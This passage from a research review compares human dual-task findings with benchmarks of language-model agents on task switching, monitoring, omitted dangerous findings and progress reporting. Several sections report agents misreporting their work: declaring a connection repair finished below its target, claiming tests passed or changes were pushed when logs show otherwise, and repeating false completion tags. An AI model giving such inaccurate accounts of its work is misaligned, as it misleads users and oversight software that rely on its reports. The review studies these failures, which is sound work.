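| Qwen3-VL | −29.0% | −0.8% |
| Pixtral | −19.0% | −3.2% |

This result looks like the reverse of the human pattern, in which unlike tasks usually interfere less, but the two are not directly comparable. The experiment measures how well a model switches tasks, while the human experiments measure how well someone keeps two tasks going. By the time the new question arrived, the earlier questions already had their answers written next to them, so the model had no unfinished work and nothing to remember, like a person who has finished one job and is starting another.

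The baseline is another reason for caution. Suppose a model scores 60 on a task with no examples, 75 after five examples of that task, and 60 after five examples of a different one. The switch cost, measured against the 75, is −20 percent, even though the model does as well after the different examples as it does with none.

Some of the drop also comes from the wording of the answers. After text examples, GPT-4.1-mini tended to give longer answers to questions about pictures, averaging 3.7 words instead of 1.7 in one pairing. It wrote "Yes, the leaves are large" where the scoring required "yes", and lost credit for a correct answer. This could account for part of the asymmetry, because two of the three image tasks required a short answer in particular words, while two of the three text tasks required only a choice between options. Kawarada and colleagues instead suggest that a long run of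 text leads the model to neglect the image, but they did not test this separately.

### Do models have separate verbal and visual limits?

One can start looking for separate memory stores in a model that accepts both text and images by measuring how much it can keep track of in each form.

*Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, including versions with and without vision, on a task called spatial *n*-back. A model saw a series of grids, each with an X in one cell, and said at each step whether the X was in the same cell as *n* steps earlier. The same series appeared either as text, with underscores for the empty cells, or as images.

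The models did better with text than with images. Trouble seeing the images doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly named the marked cell in a single grid 77 to 82 percent of the time with images and only 54 to 70 percent with text. Length doesn't explain it either, because the largest grid took up 86 tokens in both forms and the model still did worse with images.

When *n* was 2 or 3, performance often fell close to chance. Liang and colleagues looked at how strongly the models favoured "match" over "no match" at each step. For every value of *n*, this preference corresponded most closely to whether the X was where it had been one step earlier. The models seem to have drifted into an easier version of the task, so their scores at *n* = 3 do not measure how well they could remember three locations.

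The results show a difference between text and images, but they do not show that each has a separate limit. A model could do worse with images because it has a separate visual store that is poor. The same result could come from a single store if images fill it less efficiently, or if the model learned to compare items mostly from text. Many models that accept images turn them into tokens and process them with largely the same components as text, so the two probably share some capacity.

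To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to run both series at once. They could then add the two scores, each as a percentage of its single-task score, much as Pougeon and colleagues did. A total near 100 instead of 200 would suggest a shared limit, particularly if two text series gave about the same total. But the model would first have to do each version reliably alone, which these models could not do beyond *n* = 1.

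### How close existing experiments come

A full test needs to pair each of two primary tasks with each of two second tasks, and score both tasks in every pairing. No published study appears to have done this with language models, with or without tools. Emura and Sugawara's experiment used only one kind of second task, sums, so it cannot show whether interference is worse when the two tasks come from the same domain.

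Dai and Fan came closer because they combined counting with several kinds of second task and scored both answers. Their row and grid rules ended in a count, like the primary task, while the pointer chain only required following links. Models that could count further tended to do better on the family of tasks that included the row and grid rules, with correlations mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. This is some reason to treat those rules as similar to counting.

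If so, Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite of the human pattern. The pointer chain reduced how far it could count by 31.6 items, compared with 8.0 for the row rule and 10.8 for the grid rule. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the grid rule reduced the count more than the chain did, and the row rule reduced it less, so the effect of domain could go in either direction. Some of the interference may also have appeared in Claude's errors on the grids. Since counting was always the primary task, we can't tell whether the chain interferes with counting in particular or with everything.

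The closest study of agents that use tools is *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 200 repair jobs that arrived in stages. In one version the agent worked through a job's stages without interruption, and in the other it had to work on four other unfinished repairs between stages. Each job had its own copy of the code, so changes for one could not overwrite another's, but all the work took place in a single conversation.

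The interruptions lowered the agents' completion rate on primary jobs by 6.0 to 15.0 percentage points, with an average of 11.5 across seven agents. Unlike in the conversation experiments, the agents had not finished the earlier work, so they had to return to it with the right requirements in mind. But the uninterrupted sessions contained much less text, so the greater length of the interrupted sessions may account for some of the loss.

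Chang and colleagues also varied how closely related the jobs were. For half of the primary jobs, each interrupting job required changes in at least one of the same folders as the primary job. For the other half, the jobs shared no such folder. This comparison of subject matter is useful but narrow, because every job was a repair to Python code in the same project. The two halves also contained different primary jobs, and the researchers scored only the primary jobs.

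Tasks can also interfere when they call for different operations. In *Context as a Resource* (2026), a read-only restriction on one task could stop the agent from making a code change that another task in the same context required.

### The missing experiment

Call the primary tasks A and B, and the second tasks a and b, where a resembles A and b resembles B. Write C(A, a) for the cost on A when the model also does a. Then:

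average domain effect = ½ × [C(A, a) − C(A, b) + C(B, b) − C(B, a)]

This is the interaction between the two choices of task, divided by two. It compares each second task with both primary tasks, so a second task that is simply harder does not produce an effect. Suppose the primary tasks are checking accounts and planning a route, and the second tasks are doing sums and remembering places on a map. Here are two sets of invented costs, in points:

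| Case | Accounts with sums | Accounts with map | Route with sums | Route with map | Average domain effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity matters | 12 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Sums are harder | 12 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

In the second case, sums do 7 points more harm than the map to both primary tasks, so the two differences cancel out.

The experimenter would then repeat the calculation for the drops in performance on the second tasks. If both results were positive, similar tasks would be interfering with each other. If one were positive and the other equally negative, the model might only be dividing its effort differently.

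The test would also have to be large enough. With accuracy around 80 percent and 200 separate problems in each combination, the average domain effect would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. That is enough to detect an 8-point effect, like the one Izmalkova and colleagues found in people's memory for digits, but not one of 2 or 3 points. Using the same problems in each combination and running each one several times would make the estimate more precise.

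An experimenter should change only one kind of similarity at a time. To test modality, they could present a map as either an image or a list of coordinates, keeping the question and answer format the same. To test the operation, they could give the model the same document twice, asking once for a total and once for a summary.

This is harder to test in agents because they can write notes or use a calculator, and either may remove the load that the second task was meant to impose. One solution is to run the experiment without these tools, to match the human experiments more closely, and again with them, to better reflect how people use agents.

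## Can an agent watch for something else while it works?

Some second tasks only require an agent to watch for an event and act when it comes. Psychologists have studied this in humans with two kinds of experiments. In prospective-memory experiments, they tell people in advance what to watch for. In inattentional-blindness experiments, people concentrating on a task fail to notice something they weren't told to expect. Tests of AI models also fall into these two kinds, but only tests that tell the agent to watch for something can measure how much doing both tasks at once degrades performance.

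### What watching costs people

Smith (2003), in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, had people decide whether strings of letters were words. Some of them also had to remember to do something extra when certain targets appeared. Having to remember this made them slower than the others, even on strings that were not targets. Among them, those who responded more slowly also remembered the extra task more often.

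Researchers disagree about why people take longer on the primary task while watching for a target. *Cognitive Modeling of Prospective Memory* (2021) describes two theories, one by Smith and one by McDaniel and Einstein, which both hold that watching for the target uses capacity that the primary task needs. Heathcote and colleagues (2015) proposed instead that people wait a little longer before each answer so that they have time to notice a target. On this account, people choose to slow down to protect the second task, so the slowing does not show that the two tasks share a limited resource.

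How much the second duty interferes also depends on the cue. Suppose people are judging words and have to watch for the word "sister". Reading each word for the primary task already gives them what they need to spot it. If they have to watch for any word that starts with S, they must check something that the primary task doesn't require. Psychologists call the first kind of cue focal and the second nonfocal. People almost always detect focal cues more often, and they usually do the primary task faster or more accurately while watching for a focal cue (Ball, 2020). Einstein and colleagues (2005) found this difference, and also found that stressing how important it was to watch for the cue helped people catch nonfocal cues but slowed the primary task further.

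Inattentional blindness is the more famous effect. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit, according to Discover's *If You Can't Notice a Gorilla in Plain Sight*.

Experts also miss unexpected objects while searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, which are small spots that may be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists (83 percent) did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it (*Error and discrepancy in radiology*). People who miss an object may still register something about it. *Did you perceive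 the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes newer work that found signs of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen the object.

Similarity seems to help with watching. Simons and Chabris found that noticing depended on how hard the counting was and how much the unexpected object resembled the others in the display. The gorilla suit was black, and people who followed the team in black noticed it more often. Focal cues show a similar advantage because the primary task already directs people to the right information. The domain effect in memory experiments is the opposite, but the findings are compatible because two lists of words compete for storage, while a watcher who already reads the right words for the primary task has less extra work to do.

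### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory in agents. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game in which people move through imaginary days and have to remember errands, into a text simulation of seven days with 80 steps in all. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue, such as pouring coffee or checking the window. It can also do any errands that are due.

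The week contains 81 scored errands. Some depend on a time ("Send the library email at 11:50") and others on an event. Seven are announced on one day and due on a later one, and 11 messages cancel, replace or reschedule an errand. At every step the agent sees a menu that mixes real errands with irrelevant actions, of which there are 74 across the week. Doing the right errand too early counts as a mistake.

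Many cues do not appear in the scene, so the agent has to look for them in 11 channels, including a clock, email, a calendar and an appointment portal. It may check any number of channels before acting, but it gets no signal when a check would be worthwhile. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that an ideal player who checked the right channels could do every errand on time.

The menu makes the test easier than remembering an errand unaided. An entry such as "Take antibiotic at breakfast" states both the action and its cue, so the agent only has to recognise when it is breakfast time. For other errands, the menu gives the action but not the time or event that makes it due.

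The main score, Set-F1, penalises both missed errands and mistaken actions:

Set-F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + mistaken + missed)

Suppose three errands are due at one step: sending a budget note, responding to a rescheduled call and checking in with a manager. The first two rows below follow an example by Liu and Gabriel, and the third adds an agent that selects almost everything:

| Agent's choice | Correct | Mistaken | Missed | Set-F1 |
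| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget note and call | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Budget note and one irrelevant action | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| All three errands and five irrelevant actions | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

The benchmark adds up the counts for the whole week before it computes the score. An agent therefore gains nothing directly from correctly doing nothing at a step, but it loses points for acting when it shouldn't.

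Liu and Gabriel tested eight models. In the plainest set-up, a single agent had no to-do list, reminders or helpers. Its average score was 60.0 percent, ranging from 42.0 for Qwen3-8B to 72.5 for GPT-5.4 and 78.9 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The average hides very large differences between types of cue. The first percentage below follows from the benchmark's totals, and the others combine the results that Liu and Gabriel give for each channel:

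| Where the cue appears | Errands in the week | Done on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the scene | 42 | 79% |
| On the clock | 24 | 46% |
| In another channel | 15 | 3% |

The last row amounts to four successes in 120 attempts. Over eight simulated weeks, the agents made only 106 checks in 640 steps, about one every six steps. In one GPT-5.4 run, an update about a library hold made an errand due. The scene gave no hint of the update, and the agent never opened the channel that carried it. Checking more often is not enough by itself, though, as a later section on teams of agents explains.

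Delays and changes of plan also caused trouble. The agents completed 45 percent of the errands announced on an earlier day and 38 percent of those affected by a change of plan.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, later tested other models on the same week. Without any added memory system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.52 and did 43 percent of the errands on time. A Claude Haiku model did 48 percent on time but scored only 0.46 because it had more than twice as many false alarms.

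### Does PM-Bench measure interference?

The daily activity has no right answers. Liu and Gabriel check only that the agent picks one of the three options, such as pouring coffee or checking the window. The benchmark therefore can't show whether watching for something else makes an agent worse at its primary task, as Smith found it does in people.

At best, then, PM-Bench could show a dual-task cost only for the errands. Measuring that cost would require a run with the same errands, scenes and channels but no activity to choose, which Liu and Gabriel did not include. Their results therefore give dual-task performance (D in the cost formula) but not single-task performance (S).

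The activity probably doesn't explain many of the misses, since choosing between coffee and a window takes almost no work. An agent that rarely opens its email will miss messages whether or not it has anything else to do. The long history of scenes, errands and irrelevant actions may also lower performance, but that would be an effect of length or clutter, not of having a second task.

The activity could easily become a real primary task if each step contained a maths problem that the model solves some of the time. An experimenter could then score the problems and the errands, alone and together. The experimenter could also vary the cues. A number in the problem that triggers an errand would resemble a focal cue, and an email that triggers one would lie outside the primary task. PM-Bench's own comparison of cues mixes several differences together, because a cue in the scene is already in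 the context, while a cue in a channel enters it only if the agent checks that channel.

### When watching is the whole job

Some evidence on the missing baseline comes from Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, who tested agents whose only job was to monitor a website. They built ten imitation sites, including an email service, a code repository and a stock-trading app, on which events unfold over ten minutes. The 100 tasks are of three kinds:

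- In 38 *passive* tasks, the agent watches and tells the user when something happens, such as a share price reaching $500.
- In 42 *active* tasks, it also has to do something on the site, such as opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a suitable job.
- In 20 *no-operation* tasks, the event never happens, and the agent should still be watching at the end.

The agents had one of two tools for waiting. A *sleep* tool paused the agent for a chosen number of seconds, after which it had to look at the page again. A *wait-for* tool took a description of the event, compared the page with an earlier copy every second, and asked the model about any new changes. The agent resumed when the answer was yes or the time ran out. These are the success rates:

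| Model and tool | Passive | Active | No-operation | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, wait-for | 92% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 76% | 60% | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, wait-for | 63% | 12% | 95% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 53% | 14% | 100% | 46% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait-for | 50% | 24% | 95% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 39% | 36% | 95% | 49% |

GPT-4o's perfect score on the no-operation tasks with the sleep tool doesn't show that it was good at telling events from non-events, because an agent that would have missed every event still succeeds on these tasks if it keeps watching until the end. A passive task counts as solved if the agent reports at any time after the event, so an agent that never saw the event can still pass by raising a false alarm after it happened.

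Unexpectedly, GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool sometimes stopped watching too soon, even though it recognised that the event had not happened. In one case, it was asked to keep watching the chats for a message that mentioned the user, but it searched once, correctly reported that there was none, and ended the task.

When Maldaner and colleagues lengthened the waits, stretching the tasks to as much as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75 to 69 percent with the wait-for tool and from 68 to 56 percent with sleep. Most of the failures with sleep happened because the model stopped early.

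GPT-5.4 scored 92 percent on SentinelBench's passive tasks and 72.5 percent on PM-Bench's simulated week, but the tests differ too much for the gap to measure a dual-task cost. The first figure is the share of tasks solved, and the second is a Set-F1 score. A SentinelBench agent watches for one kind of event on a site the user has named, while a PM-Bench agent keeps track of dozens of errands and has to work out which channel to check. SentinelBench also shows the agent screenshots of a page that changes in real time, whereas PM-Bench is a text simulation that advances only when the agent acts.

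The comparison does support a weaker conclusion, which is that a missed cue during other work is not by itself evidence of interference, because agents make many mistakes even when they only have to watch. The choice of tool also matters. With the wait-for tool, a small program checks the page and calls the model only when the page changes, which moves part of the watching out of the agent's main loop. An experimenter who added a primary task would have to use the same tool in every condition.

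SentinelBench could supply tasks for such an experiment. The agent might reconcile accounts while it watches an inbox, with the single-task and matched-length controls described earlier. Matching length would matter because every check adds text to the context. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with sleep and 6 with wait-for, so the two ways of watching could add very different amounts of text.

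Maldaner and colleagues also cite results from Gaia2, a benchmark in which events arrive while an agent works with smartphone apps. GPT-5 solved 42.1 percent of all tasks but none of those that tested its handling of time, and the best model on those timing tasks solved 8.5 percent. The timing tasks are closer to watching while working, but the results don't include separate tests of the work and the timing, so they don't show which caused the failures.

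### Dangerous findings that nobody asked about

None of these agents had to notice something the user had not mentioned. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with an experiment modelled on the gorilla studies. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios as text, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. Four models received each scenario with three different requests: to report all clinically significant findings, to work up the nodule in detail, or to report the nodule and mention nothing else.

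These are the proportions of answers that mentioned the dangerous finding:

| Model | All findings | Detailed nodule work-up | Nodule only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Shin calls the difference between the open request and a narrow one the *inattentional gap*. The gap counts only scenarios in which the model reported the finding when asked openly, so it leaves out findings that the model couldn't recognise. The middle column is the most important, because the request for a detailed work-up left the model free to mention other things. The gap was smaller across 36 driving scenarios in which the request concerned the vehicle ahead and the text also described another hazard.

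The effect also appeared with images. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. The models mentioned the star 79 to 96 percent of the time when describing the image. When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned it, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. Some of the open descriptions may have been lucky guesses, since GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36 percent of images that had none.

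Larger models did not all do better. On 24 of the radiology scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding after a narrow request. However, it often used up its output allowance and returned nothing, so this result rests on few answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding at most 9 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent of cases, and in one reply said it couldn't "ethically ignore" the problem. It mentioned the finding 96 percent of the time even when the prompt said that any mention of other findings would count as a failure.

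### Was the model only doing what it was told?

The obvious objection is that the model was asked about a nodule and answered about the nodule, so the experiment measures obedience, not anything like blindness. Shin replies that instructions cause the human effect too, since people miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes. The instruction directs their attention, and a prompt does the same for a model. The open request then shows that the model could have reported the finding. Shin adds that the omission is just as dangerous for the patient if obedience caused it.

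The point about safety is convincing, but the analogy with people is weaker. Simons and Chabris asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, and about half said no. Those people had no reason to hold back, so their answers are evidence about what they noticed. Shin's models gave one answer to one request. A fair comparison would follow the nodule report with a second message asking whether the scan showed anything else of concern. If a model then named the pneumothorax, it would have left it out of the report without being blind to it. A score of zero is especially weak evidence of blindness when the request was to report only the nodule, because a model that noticed everything and followed the instruction would also score zero.

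Another of Shin's experiments counts against the idea that the nodule work overloaded the models. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule from none to three. The rate of reporting the dangerous finding fell from 1.00 with no questions to near zero with one. If load were the cause, more questions should have kept the rate low, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0.00 with one question to 0.88 with three. Answers also became longer, from an average of 189 characters with one question to 1,046 with three. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the number of questions, because a model writing a short, narrow reply leaves out whatever falls outside its scope. The two OpenAI models stayed at zero however long their answers were, so length is not the whole explanation. These omissions resemble Mittal's formatting failures, many of which came from how the model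 interpreted the scope of a request.

More fundamentally, Shin never assigned the models a second task, since no narrow prompt told them to watch for emergencies while they assessed the nodule. The gap therefore measures what a model reports by default when asked about something else, not a dual-task cost. That default still matters to anyone who relies on a model to report problems unprompted.

A dual-task version would ask for the detailed nodule work-up and any life-threatening finding in one prompt, then compare the results with those from each request alone. Shin's open request comes closest because it covered both the nodule and the dangerous finding. The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time, so there is no sign that they lacked the capacity to handle both in scenarios this simple. But the open request did not demand a detailed work-up, and Shin scored the quality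 of the nodule report only after the narrow request, so the experiment could not detect any loss of detail on the nodule.

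## Can an agent report on its work while doing it?

Agents often misreport their progress mid-task or don't report it at all. Dual-task interference may explain some of this, but the few direct comparisons find no consistent loss on the work itself, so there is little sign that both tasks suffer.

Progress reports matter because software often acts on them. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that 13 of the 17 agent-building frameworks they examined normally use a signal from the model to determine whether the agent continues or stops. In one test run, an agent was repairing a phone's internet connection, which had to reach 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but declared the job done, and the program stopped.

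### A tag at the end of every message

Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a faulty phone connection. They added one instruction, which was to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task:

- *needs information*, while the agent is still gathering facts
- *ready*, when it is about to act but has changed nothing yet
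- *in progress*, once something has changed but the task is unfinished
- *completed*, when nothing remains to be done

To find the true stage, the researchers replayed the conversation up to each message in a fresh copy of the simulated system and read the system's state. They counted the task as complete if the benchmark's own success tests passed at that point. On 20 tasks that end with a transfer to a human, the agent also needed to have made the transfer. They determined the right answer before they looked at the tag. The first two stages can't be told apart from the system's state, so either tag counted as correct until the agent had acted.

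Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four mostly ignored the instruction and included a tag in no more than about 10 percent of messages. The other seven included one at least 93 percent of the time, and these are the percentages of their messages with the right tag:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
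| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5 | about 16 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4 | about 54 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100 | 48.1 |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third. The table gives their scores with the wrapper removed. A program that followed the rule strictly would have found no valid tags in GPT-6 Astra's replies.

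In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong but readable mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already left. In the rest, the agent reported completion too early. The errors also often came one after another. In two thirds of GPT-4.1's conversations with at least two mid-task messages, every mid-task tag was wrong. The models may be copying their own earlier tags, which are still in their context, but the experiment can't confirm that.

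The newest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, made a different mistake. They ran most of the same tasks and did well mid-task, but kept naming an earlier stage after the task was complete. Outside the transfer tasks, GPT-6 Astra never used the *completed* tag before the customer seemed to confirm that the problem was solved. A careful human agent might wait for that too, so some of these errors may come from a stricter definition of "completed".

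### Choosing when the report is due

Researchers can't control when a report is due in a free conversation, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one, a user asks the assistant to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify everyone invited.

Each script stops at five checkpoints, and the model writes the next reply. At four of them it should report, and at the fifth it should call a tool without reporting. All the earlier turns are fixed text, including the assistant's, so a mistake at one checkpoint can't affect the next. A program then sorts the failures into four kinds:

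- The model calls a tool when it should have reported.
- It replies in words but omits the report.
- It writes a report that the program can't read.
- It names the wrong stage.

After the meeting has moved, for example, the model should tell the user that the notifications come next and tag the task as in progress. These are the percentages of fully correct replies:

| Model | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
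| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 75.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 54.6 |

The low scores in the middle columns mostly come from missing reports. When Wang and colleagues reran the same condition, the models called a tool instead of reporting in 48.1 percent of cases at these two checkpoints, omitted the report in 25.4 percent, and wrote one that the program couldn't read in 10.7 percent. They named the wrong stage in only about 4 percent, although that had been the main error on τ²-bench.

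It is debatable whether a tool call should count as a reporting failure. The instructions required a tag on text replies and forbade one on tool calls. A model that went straight to the next tool skipped a turn when it should have replied in text, but it didn't break the rule about tags. If we exclude tool calls, Qwen3.6-27B's reports were nearly as accurate at unfinished stages (49.0 percent correct) as at the end (54.6 percent). Qwen3.5-35B's reports were still much less accurate at unfinished stages (14.3 percent) than at the end (97.7 percent).

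### What helped and what didn't

The researchers then changed the reporting duty in several ways to see which part of it caused the trouble.

Telling the model the true stage made little difference. In the six models with a clear gap between unfinished and finished tasks, it closed at most a sixth of the gap, even on the most generous estimate. When models could use the same fixed tag every time, correct reporting fell in all seven, by 1.5 to 22 points, although three of the falls could be due to chance. Working out the stage therefore can't be the main difficulty in StageIF.

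A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced omissions at the two middle checkpoints from 25.4 to 16.6 percent, but it did not reduce them for tool calls, where the rate went from 48.1 to 49.7 percent. The largest overall gain for any model was 9.3 points, much less than the gaps of 29 to 89 points.

Reasoning before the reply didn't solve the problem either. In the four models where the researchers could confirm reasoning was on, it changed the rate of correct reporting at unfinished stages by between −12.5 and +7.5 points. One model's omissions fell from 37 to 21 percent, but its tool calls rose from 21 to 40 percent.

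The largest change came when Wang and colleagues took away the tool for the second step after one step was done, and told the model that another system would handle that step. The share of replies with a report rose from 30.7 to 75.8 percent, but most of these reports were wrong, and false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves.

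A follow-up tested the two changes separately. Removing the tool raised correct reporting in all eight models, by 0.3 to 18.7 points, though the smallest gains could be due to chance.

### Does the work crowd out the report?

These results fit the idea that working competes with reporting, since the model tends to leave out reports when it has something else to do. But the two may be competing for the next turn rather than for a limited mental resource. StageIF's rules don't let a model call a tool and report in the same turn, so a model that chooses to act can't also report. When the tool is unavailable, the model has to write a reply, which is where the tag belongs.

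The stage of the task, the position in the conversation and the available actions also change together. The stage where a model is ready to act always comes before the action, and the finished stage always comes last. Simply forgetting the instruction does not explain the pattern well, because reports are usually better at the last checkpoint, which is furthest from the instruction, than at the middle ones.

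A comparison of three duties on the same conversations supports this. When models had to mark only their final reply, they succeeded 99.0 percent of the time. When they had to report at every stage, they succeeded 57.4 percent of the time with a tag and 43.7 percent with an ordinary sentence such as "The task is still in progress." At the last checkpoint, they succeeded at each duty at least 97.8 percent of the time. The models could produce the reports, but they often didn't while the task was unfinished.

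Wang and colleagues came close to testing reporting on its own by asking some models only to name the stage. The models named it correctly in 98 percent of 2,654 requests. When the researchers instead let models continue replies that had left out the tag, the right tag appeared only 45 percent of the time. This suggests that many omissions come from combining the two jobs, but all these cases came from one stage, waiting for information.

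But when the researchers put the same question to models that had falsely reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the mistake. Removing the earlier tag from the conversation hardly helped. The models made the error even when reporting was their only task, so dual-task interference can't be the whole cause.

### Reports written afterwards

An agent that reports after finishing has no pending work to compete with the report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied the final messages of coding agents in 5,115 real sessions. The study used a language model to split each message into separate claims, then matched the claims to the log of the agent's actions.

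On average, the final message referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. In a second test, a model read only the final message and tried to list the kinds of action in the log, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, because a typical session had 59 actions and a summary that listed all of them would be useless. Some individual claims are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such command.

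We don't know how common these false claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check claims that simple text matching couldn't place, and then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, but they accepted only 36. They rightly drew no conclusion from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported.

The study also found that when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the actual work (correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation comes from the method, which compared the order of actions in the report with the order in the plan and in the log. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report can't look closer to the plan until the agent departs from it.

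### Does reporting make the work worse?

Interference runs both ways only if reporting also impairs the primary task. Wang and colleagues tested this by running StageIF's checkpoints with and without the paragraph about reporting. They scored the visible part of each reply by checking for required wording, such as a question about the missing detail. Of nine models, six showed no clear difference, two did better with the reporting duty, and one did worse, by 6.5 points.

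This is the right comparison, but it covers only single replies in which the model spoke. The duty also made two models less likely to speak, by 15.8 and 10.3 percentage points, though even without the duty neither spoke much more than half the time at unfinished stages.

In another experiment, eight models worked through whole tasks. They completed 40.8 percent when they had to report and 53.8 percent when they didn't. Some of that gap may come from the program ending a session whenever a report was missing, which happened in 22.7 percent of the reporting runs. Among the three models that never lost a session that way, reporting lowered GLM-5.1's completion rate by 4 points and GPT-4.1's by 11, but raised Qwen3.5-122B's by 25. So the evidence doesn't show that reporting itself consistently lowers completion. Wang and colleagues did not compare success on τ²-bench with and without the tag.

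*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer drop. When agents shopping on WebShop, a simulated online store, estimated their progress as a percentage before every action, success fell from 57.4 to 53.5 percent for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8 to 36.3 percent for GPT-5.1.

However, the agents estimated their progress in one call to the model and chose an action in a second call that included the estimate. The harm may therefore come from reading a bad estimate. In one case, the agent put its progress at 80 percent because it wrongly thought it had selected a colour. Random percentages with made-up explanations also lowered success. In three small Qwen models, real and random estimates had almost the same effect. Two models gained slightly with either kind, and the third lost 3 or 4 points.

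Ma and colleagues showed the two larger models examples with better progress estimates, which the same model had written after seeing how each attempt ended. Success rose to 59.6 percent for DeepSeek and 47.3 percent for GPT-5.1, above the scores with no estimates. Examples with random estimates gave smaller gains, so the examples themselves may account for part of the improvement. Here one task seems to have helped the other, as Navon and Gopher said it could.

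Asking for plans or status updates during a job can also make the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex stop before it has finished, according to OpenAI's developer guide. The guide recommends removing such instructions but gives no measurements. One possible reason is that many agent programs treat a message without a tool call as the final answer. If so, the program's stopping rule is partly at fault.

### Confidence ratings

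Some users ask a model to rate its confidence in each answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether solving a problem interferes with this rating in small open models. They looked for one pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked whether their answers were right, and another that tracked their stated confidence.

When the model only rated its confidence, the two patterns were unrelated or weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, they pointed in opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This suggests that solving the problem makes the rating less trustworthy. Miao and Ungar also found that artificially changing the stated confidence during a joint reply lowered accuracy. This shows that the two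 tasks can affect each other, but not that an ordinary request for a rating lowers accuracy.

By contrast, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that altering a model's internal state just before it answered did not change the confidence it then stated. The model seemed to compute its confidence separately, after answering. If the two tasks happen one after the other, they have less opportunity to interfere.

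### Required formats

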